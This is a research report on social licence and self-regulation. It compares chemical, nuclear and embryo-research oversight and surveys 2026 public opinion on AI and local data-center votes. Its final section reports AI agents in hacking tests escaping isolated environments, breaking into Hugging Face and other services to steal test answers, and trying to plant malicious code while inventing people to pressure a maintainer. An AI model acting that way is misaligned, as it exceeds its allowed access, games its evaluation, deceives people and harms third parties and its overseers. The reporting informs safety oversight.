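Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier to begin with than similar companies that did not. Members also cleaned up more slowly in the main analysis, but that gap disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to say that members improved no faster. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members cleaned up faster after 1990 than before, while members did not.

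Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier in the study, and emissions were only one of the things the codes covered. The evidence on accidents is slightly more favourable to the programme. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research that found fewer accidents among members between 1988 and 2001, but its own analysis found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010.

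Responsible Care did seem to protect the industry from spillover. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), tracked the share prices of 735 companies with chemical businesses over the five days after each of 92 accidents at other companies' plants. This is how much an average accident cost a company that operated in the same part of the industry:

| Period | Fall in an innocent company's share price |
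|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

After 1989, an accident at a member's plant did less harm to the rest of the industry than one at a non-member's plant, though members were no better protected than non-members. Barnett and King think the reason is information, because members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies. The time since Bhopal didn't explain the results, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that memories of the disaster had faded.

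Together, the two studies indicate that Responsible Care made investors less nervous about chemical companies without making its members clean up any faster. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think of pollution instead of reducing it. Share prices, however, are only indirect evidence of what the public thought.

### What certification added

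Outsiders had little confidence in the programme. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies the companies had promised to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association then arranged for members to review one another, but when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to answer. A former member of the industry's Public Advisory Panel wrote in *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished the panel in 2000.

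The law was also catching up with Responsible Care. Quality Digest reported that 87% of the programme went beyond what regulations required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. The programme had little recognition or support from outsiders, some of whom were calling for independent oversight. After an intense internal debate, the association required every member to hire an independent certifier from 2005. Members had to be certified by the end of 2007 and again every three years.

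Critics had asked for this reform, but researchers have found little benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* and found no discernible average effect. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants in the published version of their study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

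Li and colleagues suggest that companies already had good reasons to avoid accidents, so certification added nothing. Another possible reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had a proper system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, which a company could have even if its goals were modest.

### INPO and its inspectors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. The presidential commission on the accident had called on the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as the GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in 1991. INPO was meant to supplement the work of the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator.

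Its founding chairman explained the motive: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Another accident anywhere in the country could have closed every plant. Owners also had a financial motive, because American law requires every reactor owner to contribute to the damages if an accident at any other reactor costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

INPO's main tool is the peer inspection. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch the operators, examine maintenance and training, and compare the plant with the best in the country. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the grade with the utility's chief executive. Chief executives also learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, so a poor grade is embarrassing.

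INPO can't fine anyone, but a bad grade can affect a plant's insurance. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, requires INPO membership and considers the grades. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. The blogger Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, says it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant outside INPO.

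The regulator, like the insurers, adds to INPO's influence over plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had for years been pressing the plant's owner to improve.

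The industry's record since then is good. American reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity in 1980 and have run at about 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Camacho cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because the NRC tightened its rules at the same time and stronger companies bought many of the weaker plants. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives most of the credit to the utilities' staff.

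Peer inspection also misses problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. An earlier stuck valve at the same plant could have served as a warning before Three Mile Island.

### Why INPO is hard to copy

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission considered whether the oil industry should create its own version of INPO. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* concluded that companies wouldn't reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone wouldn't be enough either. BP, which operated the well, had reported a fall of about 75% in injuries and spills since 1999. But in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The company had been tracking slips and sprains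 more carefully than the risk of an explosion, so its published injury rate was a poor guide to the chance of a major accident.

The commission recognised that the two industries had a similar incentive. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes its view that the oil industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". But only 26 utilities owned all the American reactors, at 66 sites, which made them easy to bring together. Most of them didn't compete with one another for customers, so they could share what they knew, whereas oil companies compete and guard their technology.

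INPO may now face the same difficulty in its own industry. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but dozens of new companies want to build reactors. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit to a system designed for large plants.

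Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". According to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nieh was working at INPO on loan from a utility when the president nominated him to the commission. The NRC and INPO therefore rely on each other. Critics were already accusing the NRC of favouring the industry in the 1990s. Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the NRC had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

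### Embryo research and the 14-day limit

British embryo research nearly lost public permission but secured it in time. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Fertilising eggs outside the body also gave scientists human embryos to study. Many people found this alarming, and no law covered it.

In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend what the law should be. Its 16 members included doctors, scientists, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. In 1984 they recommended that embryo research be legal for up to 14 days after fertilisation and a crime after that, and that a new authority license every laboratory and clinic. Three members opposed any research on embryos.

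The limit was set at 14 days because a line of cells called the *primitive streak*, which marks where the body will form, appears at about 15 days. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to argue that it is already one particular person. Inspectors can also check a limit set in days, which they couldn't do with one based directly on moral status.

The argument continued after the report. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research. The bill failed only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and doctors then set up a voluntary licensing body, which visited laboratories and applied the committee's rules before they became law. Researchers and patients also campaigned for the research and explained its purpose to politicians.

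In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for keeping an embryo past the limit. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects everyone who does this work. By law, its chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and doctors and embryo researchers must be a minority of its members.

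The permission has lasted and expanded. In 2001 Parliament allowed research on embryonic stem cells, and in 2015 it allowed a treatment that uses genetic material from three people. Scientists had to ask first each time, and each new permission came with its own conditions.

The design of the rules may not explain all of this, because other things changed between 1985 and 1990. IVF had become familiar, and thousands of families had children because of it. Days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease. People could see what they stood to gain, which they could not with care.data. Germany reached a different answer and made embryo research a crime in 1990.

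For decades the 14-day limit also did little to restrict scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Two teams came close to the limit in 2016, and in 2024 the authority itself proposed extending it to 28 days, which only Parliament can do. The Warnock committee won the tolerance of a majority, but people who believe that an embryo is a person from fertilisation never accepted the compromise.

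### What separates the three

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | British embryo research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The companies, later one another | People from other utilities, and the NRC | A public authority with a majority from outside the field |
| Penalty for failing | In principle expulsion, which never happened | Embarrassment, costlier insurance, a report to the NRC | Loss of licence, or prison |
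| Whom the rules bound | Members, about 160 of some 1,500 companies by 1996 | Every utility with a reactor | Everyone |
| Who set the limits | The companies | The NRC set the minimum, and the industry aimed higher | Parliament, on a committee's advice |

Responsible Care lacked everything that the other two had, and even after it gained an outside check, it had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents. That suggests checks do little unless failing one brings a penalty. King and Lenox drew a similar conclusion from the early evidence, arguing that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Rules that bind every competitor also matter because a careful company with careless rivals otherwise bears the expense of its caution and still shares their reputation.

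Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. The institutions also succeeded at different things. INPO probably made reactors safer, but its grades are secret, so it can't have reassured many people directly. The embryo authority gave Parliament a reason to allow embryo research, but it is hard to tell whether the authority made British laboratories behave better, since there were few abuses to prevent.

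In both of the more successful systems, people didn't have to trust the practitioners alone. Knowles and Richards (2021) extend this point to AI in *The Sanction of Authority*. They argue that because most people can't judge whether a particular AI system is reliable, and often don't know they are dealing with one, they trust or distrust the system of rules around the technology. People need to see that there are rules, that somebody has the power to enforce them, and that companies face consequences for breaking them. Explaining how the technology works does little for this kind of trust, but documents that outside auditors can check may help a lot.

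Knowles and Richards base this on sociological theory and did not survey anyone. The Australian mining surveys support their argument, since confidence in governance was one of the best predictors of trust. But if people trust a technology because they trust the authority behind it, they also lose trust in the technology when that authority fails, as happened with British food officials after mad cow disease.

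### Did nuclear power earn its way back?

Nuclear power looks like the best evidence that good conduct wins back permission. CBS News polls found that American support for building more plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after Three Mile Island and 34% after Chernobyl. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans favoured more nuclear power plants, up from 43% in 2020. In the four decades between Chernobyl and the 2025 poll, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected the plants and no American reactor had another serious accident.

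The timing doesn't fit, however. Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour using nuclear power for electricity:

| Year | Share in favour | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 62% | Petrol prices had hit a record two years earlier |
| 2012 | 57% | A year after Fukushima |
| 2016 | 44% | Oil and gas were cheap |
| 2025 | 61% | Electricity was getting dearer and demand was rising |

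The plants ran about equally well throughout those 15 years, so their performance can't explain why support fell 18 points and then rose 17. Fukushima made little visible difference to support, which had also been 57% in a survey days before the accident. Gallup named cheap energy as a likely reason for the 2016 low.

Polls in other countries show the same pattern. Russia's invasion of Ukraine sharply raised energy prices in 2022. In April 2023, when Germany closed its last three reactors, 59% of Germans said in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that the closure was wrong. In Japan, an *Asahi Shimbun* poll in February 2023 found 51% in favour of restarting reactors and 42% against, the first majority in favour since the Fukushima accident. The owner of the Fukushima plant had done little to earn this support. In 2021, Japan's regulator had barred the company from running its largest remaining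 plant because of serious security lapses.

Concern about the climate probably helped too, but it is a weaker explanation for the United States. Americans became much more worried about global warming between 2015 and 2017, when support for nuclear power was near its lowest. Support has since risen among both Republicans and Democrats, and it is higher among Republicans, who worry less about the climate.

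Good conduct may still have been necessary. If an American reactor had melted down in 2021, high energy prices would probably not have won nuclear power majority support. Decades without an accident don't seem to have made people like nuclear power, but they left people free to change their minds when they needed the electricity. The mining surveys also found acceptance without much trust. Acceptance of nuclear power could fade again when energy becomes cheap.

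National polls are also weak evidence of whether people would accept a nuclear site nearby. In *A social license for nuclear technologies*, Hoedl (2019) doubts that consultation alone can overcome decades of distrust in the industry, although climate change and new companies may give it a chance to regain trust. Hoedl's best examples of success are the Swedish and Finnish plans to bury nuclear waste. In the 1980s, protesters in Sweden drove away teams drilling test holes for a site. The waste company then began asking for volunteers and promised to leave any municipality that refused. It left two that voted no in referendums in the 1990s. Östhammar, which already had a nuclear plant, agreed to take the waste, and construction began there in January 2025. In the United States, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in 1987 over Nevada's objections. The government spent billions of dollars on the site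 but has never stored any waste there.

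## How much permission frontier AI has now

Opinion polls on AI cover a much shorter period than those on nuclear power. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned, more excited or equally both. McClain and Park (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026) report that 52% of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. The share who were more excited had halved, to 9%.

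Almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was making AI familiar to the public. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and with a margin of error of 1.8 points, those later changes are too small to be meaningful. Americans don't seem to have withdrawn their permission after a particular disaster. Even in 2021, twice as many were concerned as excited, so AI companies had little enthusiasm to lose.

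Average concern about AI in the United States has stayed flat, but young adults may be turning against the technology. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%.

### How much the wording matters

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples. One was from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The table shows an earlier round of that survey than Roser used.

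| Poll (all 2026) | Adults and dates | What people chose between | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488, June | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% |
| Bentley–Gallup | 3,270, May | More harm, more good, or a middle answer | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397, March | More harm or more good in their daily lives | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg | 1,330, February to March | Very negative to very positive, with a middle answer | 42% | 17% |
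| Ipsos | 2,545, October | Extremely bad to extremely good for society | 17% said "extremely bad" | 2% said "extremely good" |

Every poll found more people negative about AI than positive. The negative share was almost the same in Pew's survey and Quinnipiac's, but the positive share was 9% in Pew's, which offered a middle answer, and 34% in Quinnipiac's. This suggests that many people who gave the middle answer would say AI does more good than harm if they had to choose. This is only a guess, because the two polls asked different questions of different people, but if it is right, American opinion is less lopsided than Pew's figures make it look.

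The polls also differ on the trend. Pew found almost no change between 2025 and 2026, but Semafor reports that the share of Americans who told Bentley University and Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%. Gallup describes this as a reversal after two years of improving attitudes, and it too found the sharpest change among young adults.

Americans agree more about the speed of development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Pew found almost the same overall share, 63%, in February.

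Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks the danger is remote can still be somewhat concerned about it, so the 38% who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

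### Trust in the technology, the companies and the government

A person can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company that built it, or trust neither but expect the government to keep both under control. Polls about "trust in AI" often don't separate these kinds of trust.

Trust in AI usually means believing its answers. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries in 2026 and found that people who used AI daily tended to trust it to give accurate information. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Gallup senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell said the survey did not measure whether people thought AI was safe, fair or likely to serve their interests.

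Americans have much less trust in the companies. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and 3% had a lot. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Bentley and Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

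Americans also doubt AI companies' motives for seeking regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults in which only 9% thought the rules these companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public.

Confidence in the government is no higher. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over that period, the share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. A Republican president had replaced a Democratic one, so many people were probably judging the president rather than the regulators. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

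Low confidence in the government probably makes the companies harder to trust, as the Australian mining surveys suggest. Americans seem to want independent oversight of AI more than they believe they have it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety and that only 16% would let each company write its own rules. This kind of independence is close to what separated the American nuclear inspectors and the British embryo authority from the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

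### Whether people tell the companies apart

The damage from one AI company's failure will depend partly on whether the public can tell that company apart from the others. The polls give little direct evidence on this, because they mostly ask about "AI companies" or their leaders as a group.

The best available clue to whether people can tell AI companies apart is which products they use. In Pew's February survey, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Anthropic's Claude. So most Americans know Anthropic only by reputation, if at all, and more than half don't use even the most popular chatbot. People who use one product may well have an opinion of its maker, but those who use none have little reason to know that the companies differ in how they treat safety. A serious failure at one company would probably make these people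 more suspicious of every AI company, just as Bhopal made people more suspicious of chemical companies that had no part in it.

### Whether use counts as consent

More than a billion people use AI, which seems at odds with the polls. In the United States, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and about a quarter use them every day. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November.

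The argument for treating use as permission is that people's actions show what they want. Among American adults, 25% use chatbots for entertainment and 10% for emotional support, which nobody has to do. Three in ten adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Such benefits probably make people more willing to accept AI, as they did with mining in Australia.

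But even heavy users of AI don't approve of it much. Annenberg found that they were more negative than positive, by 34% to 23%, though non-users were far more so, by 46% to 11%. In Pew's survey, adults under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. Heavy users do tend to have less negative views than other people, in the United States and in most of the countries Gallup surveyed. Diego-Rosell says nobody knows whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or whether comfortable people use it more.

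Some use isn't a free choice either. Among employed Americans, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, some of them presumably because a manager expects it. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, whether or not users asked for them. High take-up of Singapore's contact-tracing scheme was weak evidence of approval for the same reason.

Someone who freely chooses to ask ChatGPT for a recipe hasn't agreed to the company's plans to build more powerful systems, and refusing to use it wouldn't stop those plans. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Patients could keep their records out of the care.data database by opting out, but workers who expect AI to reduce jobs can't escape the effect by avoiding AI. They may even have a good reason to learn it faster than everyone else.

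Use is better evidence of what the pulp mill researchers called an economic licence, the demand from customers and investors that keeps a company in business. Use also gives the companies some protection, since a politician who tried to take chatbots away would anger many voters. But voters who want to keep chatbots can still support strict rules on the companies, and most Americans seem comfortable holding both positions.

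### The United States is unusual

Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries in the Gallup and Microsoft survey. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell suggests that where people are already under stress, their mood may partly affect their answers about AI.

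Other polls also show regional differences. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans thought AI's impact on society today was mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. Southeast Asian countries are among the world's most optimistic about AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. Another poll, described by GZERO Media (2026), asked whether AI would make society better or worse. Respondents in the United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Respondents in Nigeria were the most positive, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

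Worry about AI is high in some rich countries where many people use it every day, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". One explanation is that people in rich countries have more office jobs to lose, while people in poorer ones expect AI to bring growth. Use alone doesn't explain the pattern. Economics Observatory cites estimates that over 60% of people in Singapore and 55% of adults in the United States use AI tools, but only about 35% of people in Britain, which is also among the more worried countries.

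Optimism and worry about AI can rise together. Stanford HAI also reports that the share of people worldwide who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said the products made them nervous rose to 52%. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, a median of 42% of adults were equally concerned and excited, 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited.

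International polls that recruit people online may overstate enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries, where they tend to reach richer and more urban people. None of these questions is about the companies, and an Indian respondent who expects AI to help society may have no view of OpenAI or Google.

### The data center votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans in some towns could vote on data centers, not just answer surveys. Data centers are the large buildings full of computers where AI companies train and run their models, and they use a great deal of electricity and often water. According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 41 local measures on data centers were on the ballot in 10 states, and voters went against data centers in all but one.

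Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, together more than two thirds of the total. Each state already has over 200 data centers. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the demand of 20,000 American homes. Five others, including Granville and Urbana, banned data centers outright. In Wisconsin, one community decided to require voter approval for any development costing over $450 million. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, were the exception and rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

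Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, puts the overall vote against data center development at 77%. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, names five Ohio communities where the measures won more than 70% of the vote, and counts votes in 13 states, not 10.

The score of 40 to 1 slightly overstates what changed, because some of the measures in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory and officials could ignore them. Citizens' groups started more than half of the measures, presumably where opposition was already strong, so the 77% doesn't represent the whole country. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

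### What the voters objected to

Most of the objections to data centers were similar to those that people living near a pulp mill might raise. Voters worried about the centers' use of water, electricity and land, the noise of cooling systems and generators, and the strain on the local grid. Rising utility bills were probably the most common complaint. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people raised bills and data centers "almost every time" he knocked on a door. In Texas, campaigners pointed to a sales tax exemption for data centers that could cost the state up to $3.3 billion.

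Supporters of data centers can point to jobs, investment and property tax revenue. But much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere who use the services, while residents of the host town live with the noise and the strain on the grid.

Residents also wanted a say in the decision. Mahoney traces the movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI and the lack of public oversight. The Wisconsin measure doesn't ban large projects but lets voters veto each one, much as Sweden's nuclear waste company gave a veto to the municipalities it approached.

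The industry's heavy spending on the elections had little effect. A network linked to Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on races around the country. One of its affiliates focused on Ohio, where the data center measures passed easily.

### How far the votes were a verdict on AI

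The votes were literally about data centers, which also run streaming services and social media. A town could reject one because of its generators even if most of its residents use ChatGPT. Candidates who campaigned against data centers often tied them to the cost of living, and Ruddock, who is sympathetic to the opponents, concedes that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. An AI company that generated its own electricity, recycled its water and paid the town generously might do much better in such votes.

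Some evidence suggests that the rules on AI itself also matter. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters who had to choose between pairs of policies. In one pairing, 57% preferred banning a local data center to having one built under no AI-specific rules. The option with required safeguards won every pairing that included it. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and forced choices can make opinions look firmer than they are. Still, the result suggests that some opposition to data centers would soften if people thought somebody was controlling what the computers inside them do.

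The votes may also have drawn in people with wider complaints, because a data centre needs local approval and an AI model doesn't. Someone in Ohio who fears losing a job to AI can't vote against the next version of ChatGPT, but can vote against a data centre down the road. New Zealand's planning law gave the neighbours of a pulp mill a similar opportunity. Nobody has measured how many voters had such motives, and complaints about bills and noise are enough to explain most of the results.

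Whatever the voters' motives, companies that move a project to another town face a harder and slower search for a site each time. Delay was also the most common cost of conflict for mining companies. The pressure has reached the state level too, with the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine both calling for a pause in data center construction.

### Where frontier AI stands on the ladder

On Thomson and Boutilier's ladder of permission, people who accept an activity tolerate it, and they approve of it only once they find the company credible. In the United States, frontier AI is at the bottom of the "accepted" level. When Quinnipiac offered people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A CBS News poll in September also found that Americans wanted to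 slow AI development, not stop it. So most people will tolerate frontier AI, but on conditions they don't think anyone is enforcing.

| Place | Likely level | Why |
|---|---|---|
| American towns that voted for bans | Withheld, for data centers | Voters refused them by large margins |
| United States | Barely accepted | Most people want AI slower, few trust the companies, but more want a slowdown than a halt |
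| Canada, Britain, France, Germany | Probably accepted | People expect AI to make society worse, on balance, but use it |
| Nigeria, Vietnam, India, Brazil | At least accepted | People expect AI to make society better, but the polls don't show whether they trust the companies |
| Egypt, Palestine | Unclear | Negative feelings about AI may reflect wider hardship |

The rows for other countries are much less certain than those for the United States, because they rest on one or two questions about AI in general. The ladder was also designed for a company and the community around its mine, so a single level for a whole country averages over people who disagree. American Democrats and Republicans, for example, differ by 22 points on whether AI is moving too quickly.

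No country in the table clearly reaches the "approved" level. That would require people to believe what the companies tell them, and in the United States, where the evidence is best, most people don't.

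## Which AI incidents have changed the law

Most Americans want independent experts to test AI systems for safety, but Congress has passed no law that requires it. State legislatures have responded most clearly to the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Two incidents in 2026 raised larger questions about the technology, but Congress passed no law in response to either. In one, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. In the other, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Iran, in a war in which the US military used AI to help find targets. The federal government's most forceful act against an AI company, a June 2026 order that took two models off the market, was not a response to a public disaster.

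### The chatbot deaths

A companion chatbot simulates a personal relationship with its user, often while playing a character. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on one such service, Character.AI. His death got little national attention until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

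The parents' lawyers quoted the conversations in the lawsuits, so newspapers could print what a chatbot had written to a child in the months before he died. Few industrial accidents leave a record like that. The lawsuits drew public attention to the dangers of chatbots, as the newspaper story about Frances Kelsey had done for thalidomide. Many readers also had children who used these products, so they didn't need to be persuaded that it could happen in their own families.

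New York acted first, with a law that took effect in November 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to look for signs that a user is considering suicide, refer that user to crisis services, and regularly remind people that they aren't talking to a human. In California, state senator Steve Padilla introduced a similar bill, SB 243, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Raine died. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and the Raine family sued about two weeks before the State Assembly passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

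SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot has to suggest a break and remind the user that it isn't human at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom thought it could ban minors from using the products altogether. The more ambitious proposal failed, as the price controls in Kefauver's drug bill had.

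Whether chatbots are to blame for these deaths is less settled than the new laws suggest. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. Garcia had sued both Character.AI and Google, and they agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided her case. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which was more than a million people in October 2025, have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With numbers that large, some people who die by suicide will have talked to a chatbot beforehand whatever it wrote to them, so individual cases can't show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. But the case for the new laws doesn't depend much on the answer, because referring a suicidal user to a crisis line costs little and is sensible either way.

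Congress has been slower, though both parties want rules in this area. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill from its Republican chair, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Brian Schatz. According to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, companies would have to set their chatbots to the most protective settings by default and make reasonable efforts to stop them from materially assisting suicide. Cruz presented the bill as a way for parents to "oversee their children's use of chatbots".

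### Break-ins during safety tests

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and data. In mid-July 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could hack, and had reduced some of their safeguards to see their full ability. The models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

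Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI found that the models had also got into accounts on four other services. It reported no sign that the models had any goal beyond passing the test, deactivated the prototype, and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to disclose the remaining details.

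Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations, as it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the tests. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure to train the models properly, a view that suits the company but also fits most of the details it gave.

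The third disclosure came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test of hacking skills. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that several of the attempts had nearly succeeded.

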